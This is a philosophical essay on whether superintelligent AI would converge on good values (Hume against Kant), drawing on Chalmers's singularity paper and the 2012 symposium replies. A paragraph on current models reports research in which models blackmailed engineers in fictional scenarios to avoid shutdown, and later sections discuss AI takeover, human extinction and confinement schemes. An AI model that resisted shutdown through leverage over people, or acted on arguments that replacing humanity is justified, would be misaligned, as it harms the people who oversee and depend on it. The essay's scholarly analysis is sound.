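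Learning requires a standard of correctness, and Hume's followers will point out that if a deeper goal supplies the standard, that goal was the real one all along. Petersen instead uses overall coherence among the machine's beliefs and goals as the standard, since coherence is too formal to count as a goal. He thinks people do something similar when they work out what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to value warmth over money.

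Petersen then argues from coherence to ethics. A coherent machine has to plan for its future selves. Because software can be copied and split, the machine will find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, or between itself and its designers. To find out what its goal is, it will consider what its designers wanted, which was presumably paperclips that someone could use. Their goals in turn aren't sharply separate from other people's, so the machine ends up looking for coherence among the goals of all creatures. Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

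The later steps of Petersen's argument are the weakest. Two people's goals can differ greatly even if there is no sharp boundary between them, just as day differs from night despite dusk. A machine could treat its designers' wishes as information about its origins without adopting them. Similarly, many people use contraception even though they know that evolution shaped them to reproduce. Petersen admits that his argument does not cover a machine with a goal simple enough to program directly, such as making the largest number of objects that fit an exact physical description. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30 per cent, and he agrees with Bostrom that people should proceed very carefully.

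Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three other possibilities in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*. Treating people well might serve a machine's existing goals, the machine might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each either insufficient or unlikely without deliberate design.

### Evidence from current models

Recent research is mixed on whether more capable models behave better. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 75 model configurations and finds that a tenfold increase in size reduces the distance between a model's moral judgments and human preferences by about a fifth. Size predicts conduct less reliably. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which puts agents under pressure to meet performance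 targets, the larger model behaved worse in one family and better in another. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) adds to evidence that larger models are more prone to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model harmful in general. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), follows up an earlier finding that models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's companion post, *Teaching Claude why*, reports blackmail rates of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic had worked to reduce blackmail, partly by training on cases in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, so the improvement is evidence about training more than about intelligence. In *Model Spec Midtraining*,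 Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they trained on beforehand. A fairer test of Kant's thesis would make a model more capable without training it to behave well, though any model that learned from human writing would still have absorbed a great deal of moral opinion. Misconduct by current models is also weak evidence against Kant, because they are not fully rational.

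### Would a supermoral machine be good for people?

Chalmers expects that a supermoral AI++ would be benign, but this is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that replacing humanity might be good from a neutral standpoint if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. A supermoral machine that judged this view correct might replace people for moral reasons. Dung accepts in a footnote that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and adds that people probably ought not to resist it.

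Kant's own ethics gives people more protection. He held that every rational being has a dignity that others must respect, so a machine that followed his ethics could not dispose of people just because it was cleverer. It might still interfere with what they do. Hooker and Kim hold that coercion does not violate anyone's autonomy if it prevents only unethical behaviour, and they would let a robot grab the arm of someone stealing a phone. If eating meat is wrong, a supermoral machine might also stop people from eating it.

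The Oxford University Press post describes a worse possibility. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with almost any goal, and a superintelligence would not be satisfied with what humans understand. In trying to fully understand the universe, it might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and give up its earlier goals to serve it. People might not matter to that purpose at all. The philosopher Tim Mulgan defends a view of this kind, called ananthropocentric purposivism in his University of St Andrews profile, *Prof Tim Mulgan*.

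Some people would plan as if Hume were right, because they think the danger lies there. If Kant is right, they expect superintelligent machines to find the correct values and be friendly. Oxford University Press's post calls this optimism "illicitly anthropocentric", because it assumes that the correct values favour human beings. The post also argues that trying to build a friendly machine could backfire. To be reliably friendly, a machine would have to understand from the inside what it is like to suffer or to have one's plans thwarted, so it would have to be a rational agent. If Kant is right, the values of rational agents converge, so a machine designed to care for people might realise that people do not matter. People could then be worse off than if nobody had tried to make the machine friendly.

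This last argument depends on the claim that reliable friendliness requires understanding human feelings from the inside. But a machine might predict those feelings very accurately without having any of its own, and a Humean would see no reason it could not help people indefinitely.

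## How the 2012 symposium responded

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two special issues to Chalmers's paper, with 26 commentaries and his reply. Awret, the guest editor, recalls agreeing on the project with Chalmers at the end of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. Nine of the contributors were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers. The rest included an economist, a physicist, a psychiatrist and two writers.

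Few of the symposium's contributors wrote mainly about what a superintelligence would value. By Chalmers's count, about twelve papers asked whether there would be a singularity, or human-level AI at all. Three concerned consciousness, three personal identity, and two the links between the singularity and other fields. Only six dealt with how people should handle a singularity or what it would be like, and the nine philosophers wrote none of these. Barry Dainton, for instance, discussed personal identity and whether people already live in a simulation. Daniel Dennett put the singularity aside and asked why Chalmers thinks that consciousness goes beyond the physical facts.

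Jesse Prinz's paper bears on the question indirectly. He suggests that if people live in a simulation, the superintelligent beings who run it will probably destroy them before they can build an AI++ and become a threat. That would be surprising if intelligence brought benevolence. Chalmers answers that such beings would probably run millions of simulations at once without watching them, and could keep the unwatched ones from doing any harm. He does not suggest that the simulators might be too moral to kill everyone.

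Another of the philosophers, Steinhart (2012), mentions the passage on Kant in one sentence of *The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind*, about a "Kantian link between intelligence and benevolence", but doesn't assess whether the link holds. He asks what laws such machines would make for people who had moved from brains to computers, and suggests that the machines might edit those people's minds to remove lust and aggression. This is a worry for anyone who hopes a supermoral machine would serve the values people have now, because the machine might prefer to correct those values.

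The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Frank Tipler gave the two most direct answers. Chalmers counts both among the four contributors who wholeheartedly expected a singularity.

### Schmidhuber and the values of the survivors

In *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!*, Schmidhuber complains that people who discuss the singularity in the abstract have not kept up with AI research. He quotes Chalmers on Kant and replies that the machines that survive will define in hindsight what "moral" means.

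If Schmidhuber is right, a morality explosion is guaranteed, but that is no comfort, because whatever the last machines value will count as moral, including exterminating people if that is how they came to be the last. Kant, by contrast, thought that a false promise was wrong for every rational being and would still be wrong if all the honest ones had died out. Schmidhuber's remark is better read as a prediction about who will be left to use the word "moral" than as an account of what is right. The prediction is plausible, since only surviving agents can promote their values.

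Schmidhuber's own design, a theoretical self-rewriting program called the Gödel machine, can change even its utility function. If u is its current utility function, it adopts a new program only when it can prove that

expected u after switching now > expected u after continuing to search for something better.

The new program may contain a different utility function, u′, but the machine does not use u′ in the comparison. Suppose the machine values winning chess games, but calculating its exact utility takes so long that it loses on time. If it proves that it will win more games with a quick rule of thumb, it might replace the exact calculation with that rule. A machine that valued losing would use the same method to make a different change.

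Awret classes Gödel machines as Kantian because they connect morality with rationality, even if they eventually decide to rid the planet of sentient biological life. He explains the contrast between Humean and Kantian differently from Chalmers. For Awret, a Humean approach keeps values largely independent of intelligence, for example in a fixed utility function, while a Kantian approach lets the machine revise its values rationally. The Gödel machine revises its values by proof, so it counts as Kantian under Awret's definition.

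But that definition is too broad. In Hume's own example, someone stops wanting a fruit on learning that it tastes bad, and this is also revising a desire in the light of reason. Chalmers's question depends on the standard that the machine uses to judge a revision. The Gödel machine uses its old values, so it is Humean in Chalmers's sense. Two Gödel machines with equal skill at proving theorems could start with opposite utility functions and stay opposed forever without either making a mistake.

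Schmidhuber himself seems to take the Humean view. In the LessWrong thread *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* (lukeprog 2012), which discusses the first special issue, the commenter Wei Dai quotes him on a recipe for practical self-improving machines, in the form of code "into which one can plug arbitrary utility functions". If any utility function will do, intelligence does not constrain values. Wei Dai objected that nobody sensible would put such a recipe on the internet.

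In this design, the machine judges each change by its old utility function, taking into account the later changes that the new program would make, so its values should not drift by accident over a long series of rewrites. This protection depends on the machine's assumptions about the world, because a valid proof from a false assumption can still lead to a disastrous change. It also does not correct bad initial values. Awret remarks that constraining the machine's evolving values would significantly reduce its capacity, which gives a developer in a hurry a reason not to constrain them.

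Chalmers replied only to the claim that AI research was close to its goal. He advised some caution about AI researchers who make bold claims for their own frameworks, and noted that working Gödel machines lagged far behind the theory. Schmidhuber had also pointed to his group's neural networks, which were winning image recognition contests, though he described them as less than universal. Neural networks later transformed AI. They do not consult an explicit utility function before each change to themselves, so the Gödel machine's Humean structure is a poor guide to how their values form.

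### Tipler's ethics of honesty

Tipler comes much closer to Kant. Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, says that science and rationality have an ethical system built into them, and that the distinction between facts and values, which philosophers usually trace to Hume, is therefore "nonsense". He starts from a passage in which the physicist Richard Feynman describes how scientists ought to work. His argument runs roughly as follows:

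1. Feynman's description of science consists of moral imperatives, above all to be honest.
2. It describes rational thought in general as well as science.
3. A machine with human-level intelligence must think rationally, so it must incorporate this ethical system.
4. Destroying other rational beings would make the required honesty impossible.
5. The ethical system therefore stops AIs from destroying humanity.

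The first three steps are partly right, because a machine that ignored inconvenient evidence would have false beliefs and be bad at science. Awret, who also sees a Kantian element here, observes that requiring scientific honesty could only improve AI+ and AI++, whereas constraining a Gödel machine's values would weaken it.

But a rule can be essential to an activity without being a moral rule. A poisoner who wants to get the dose right must also attend to the evidence and not fool himself. Kant called such rules hypothetical imperatives because they apply only to someone who wants the result, whereas the categorical imperatives of morality apply whatever one wants. "Report your results accurately if you want to understand the world" is hypothetical. Tipler needs it to be categorical, but nothing in the practice of science makes it so.

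The fourth step is weaker still. Killing people is not a form of lying, so machines could share all their data, admit all their errors and still agree to convert the Earth into laboratories. Fritz Haber won a Nobel Prize for his chemistry and also organised Germany's first large chlorine attack in 1915.

Tipler could say that honest inquiry needs critics, and that a machine that destroyed other thinkers would lose the chance to have them point out its errors. This version gives a machine some reason to spare rational beings, but only if they are good critics. An AI++ is as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond mice, so it would get better criticism from other machines. It might keep a few people in case they noticed something, but that falls far short of keeping humanity safe.

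Tipler claims that the built-in ethics would stop AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so". This is stronger than the usual Kantian hope that a rational machine would not wish to. It also fits badly with his view that human brains contain the same ethical system, whether or not people want to use it in all circumstances. People can commit mass murder despite having that system, and he gives no reason why a machine could not do the same.

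He also compares machines to children, who try to keep their parents alive if it does not cost too much, and he says that in the far future it won't. But machines are only figuratively anyone's children, and they need not have the affection that makes real children do this. The argument about cost also leaves out the period before the far future, when people and machines might want the same land and energy.

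Tipler's good outcome may not include human beings in their present form. He calls the singularity good because no life can survive without it. On his account, the universe will eventually collapse, and only machines or uploaded minds could endure the heat. In *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), he expects AIs and human "downloads" to colonise space and calls them basically the same organism. That future might be good by a neutral standard, but someone who cares about the people now living would want to know what happens to them before then.

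Chalmers discussed only the physics, not the ethics of honesty. He thought most physicists would question several of Tipler's claims, and he added that even if a collapsing universe did need intelligent management, a machine of human intelligence or less might be able to provide it.

### Shanahan: intelligence without a self

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan also thinks that a more advanced mind might have different motives, though he does not discuss Kant's ethics. In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), he complains that popular accounts offer only two kinds of superintelligence, the benevolent and the psychopathic, and that both are human stereotypes. He describes a third, which he calls post-reflective.

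A reflective mind can ask whether everything it perceives is an illusion. Descartes asked this and concluded that at least he existed. Shanahan thinks this line of thought commits people to a sharp metaphysical division between the self and the world, and that evolution built this commitment into human brains because it helps organisms survive. A post-reflective mind would have worked through such questions and stopped being troubled by them, somewhat as Zen Buddhists and the later Wittgenstein recommend.

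Machines might find this easier than people do. Shanahan adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell and imagines creatures that regularly split in two and merge with one another, passing on their memories. Between these events they last long enough to follow a train of thought, and together they can do science. But no individual lasts long enough to have much of a life story, so the idea of a permanent self would mean little to them. Software could be copied and merged in much the same way.

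Shanahan sees no reason to expect a post-reflective mind to reproduce or modify itself. If every AI+ were post-reflective, there might be no successors, and the intelligence explosion would stop before AI++. He adds that AI++ could arrive before minds become post-reflective, since that change is not tied to any particular level of intelligence, and that powerful and destructive machines could remain at an earlier stage.

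Insight changes what the machine wants, but Shanahan explains the change by a desire it already had, which is consistent with Hume's view. He supposes that a sophisticated mind can suffer and will want to be free of suffering. Once it understands that the post-reflective condition offers a way out, it tries to bring that condition about. The insight also removes only those motives that depend on the idea of a self. A machine devoted to making paperclips might stop fearing its own extinction and still want paperclips, and it would not necessarily start to care about others because it had stopped caring about itself.

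Chalmers was struck that Shanahan's superintelligent beings hold the views Shanahan himself favors. He joked that, by the same reasoning, AI++ systems "will certainly be dualists", as he is. He thought they would more likely have philosophical insights nobody has anticipated, and that these insights might be the best hope for progress on problems like consciousness. The same concern applies to a Kantian who expects superintelligent machines to be Kantians, or a utilitarian who expects them to be utilitarians. Their forecasts may rest only on their own opinions.

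### Can law or supervision take the place of values?

Robin Hanson's contribution would make the question less urgent. He compares the conflict between people and machines to the conflict between generations. Older people want to keep their power and younger people want to take it, and societies manage this through contracts in which the old pay the young to remain loyal in certain ways. People with enforceable claims on their grandchildren do not need them to share all their values. Awret says that in Hanson's scenario the law would even oblige AI++ to upload people.

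Chalmers repeats that machines much more powerful than people may have little incentive to respect human law, and adds that people may have too little to offer in return for the machines' loyalty. Both problems depend on what the machines want, and even values similar to human ones may not be enough, as the history of invading and indigenous peoples suggests. So Hanson's proposal still requires designers to get the machines' values within some acceptable range.

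Hanson's best answer is probably that machines would need property and contract law to deal with one another, and that even selfish machines would have a reason not to rob people because doing so would undermine that system. But the invaders Chalmers mentions had property law too, and many enforced it strictly among themselves while taking other people's land. Machines could similarly respect one another's property while taking people's.

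The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman machine that would watch over the world and prevent anyone from building anything smarter until people understood the risks. Chalmers worries that, because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal intelligence, somebody will probably have an ordinary system at level n + 1 by the time a nanny exists at level n. If Kant is right, a machine more rational than its makers might also decide that holding back progress was not worth doing. Goertzel's plan needs a guardian with fixed values, which is easier to imagine on Hume's view.

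### Where values come from

Several other contributors questioned whether designers could simply install values in a machine, as the Humean picture suggests. Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence cannot be separated from its surroundings. Chalmers reads him as saying that values need a rich environment, and that a lack of values would slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers replies that AI can have a rich environment, in a robot body or a detailed simulation, with other intelligent systems around it.

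This deals with the threat to the explosion but not with which values the machine would acquire, since rich environments have produced both dangerous and helpful animals. Heylighen's view is also a problem for Chalmers's plan to study early AI in a sealed virtual world. If Awret summarises him correctly, confinement would greatly reduce the machine's abilities, so a system that behaved well inside might be neither very capable nor much like the one people eventually released.

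The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, according to Awret, thinks that consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. If she is right and machines are not conscious, then strictly speaking they would have no values, good or bad, but they could still act exactly as if they wanted to get rid of people. Chalmers replied that his argument works just as well if intelligence means understanding, but he did not address her point about values.

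The writer Pamela McCorduck objected that human values are too varied for simple constraints of the kind Chalmers discusses. This problem is harder on a Humean view, because if reason does not favour some values over others, somebody has to choose whose values to give the machine. On a Kantian view, a sufficiently rational machine might settle human disagreements on their merits, though many people would dislike the result.

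Marcus Hutter, another AI researcher, is known for AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is about as pure an example of Hume's view as anyone has written down, because its definition does not limit what earns the reward.

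In his symposium paper, Hutter writes that AIXI would probably reproduce if it believed that descendants would be useful for its own goals. In the discussion that lukeprog opened, Wei Dai pointed out that AIXI would then have no reason to create another AIXI. If machine A wants its own reward to be high, an exact copy, B, would want B's reward to be high and would not care about A's. A would do better to build a servant that wants A to be rewarded.

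This complicates Chalmers's expectation that machines will pass their values on. A machine can share a value such as scientific progress with its successor, but if it values its own reward or survival, copying that value exactly creates a rival. Each machine in a self-interested series might therefore try to make its successor obedient rather than give it the same values, and would face the same problem that people face with the first AI.

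### What Chalmers took up in his reply

Chalmers's reply never mentions Hume or Kant. He answers the objections to his argument for an intelligence explosion in detail, and later spends several pages on consciousness and personal identity. He makes only a few comments on each of the six papers about how to handle a singularity and what it would be like. Most of them did not engage closely with his article, which he thought appropriate because "these were the areas in which my article had the least to say". He discusses values mainly in his answer to Hanson. He also disagrees with Roman Yampolskiy, who thought that people should never release a confined AI, even if they had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers expects somebody to produce an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and would prefer the first one to be benign.

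Chalmers is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, the assumption that more intelligent systems can design correspondingly more intelligent successors. He thinks the prospects for a full singularity may depend on it. To show how such an assumption could fail, he retells a teacher's parody of Good's argument, which he heard at Berkeley. A superteacher could teach people to be even better teachers, who could train better ones still, producing a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better can make pupils 10 per cent better, and he thinks the limits of the human brain might bring diminishing returns. If the first generation improved on its teachers by 10 per cent, the next by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent and so on, no generation would ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the original teachers.

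Chalmers does not apply the parody to morality, but it works there too. Good people do not reliably raise children who are better than they are, and a very moral machine could be no good at making its successors more moral. A morality explosion would need either its own proportionality thesis or a reliable link from intelligence to morality, and the symposium supplied neither.
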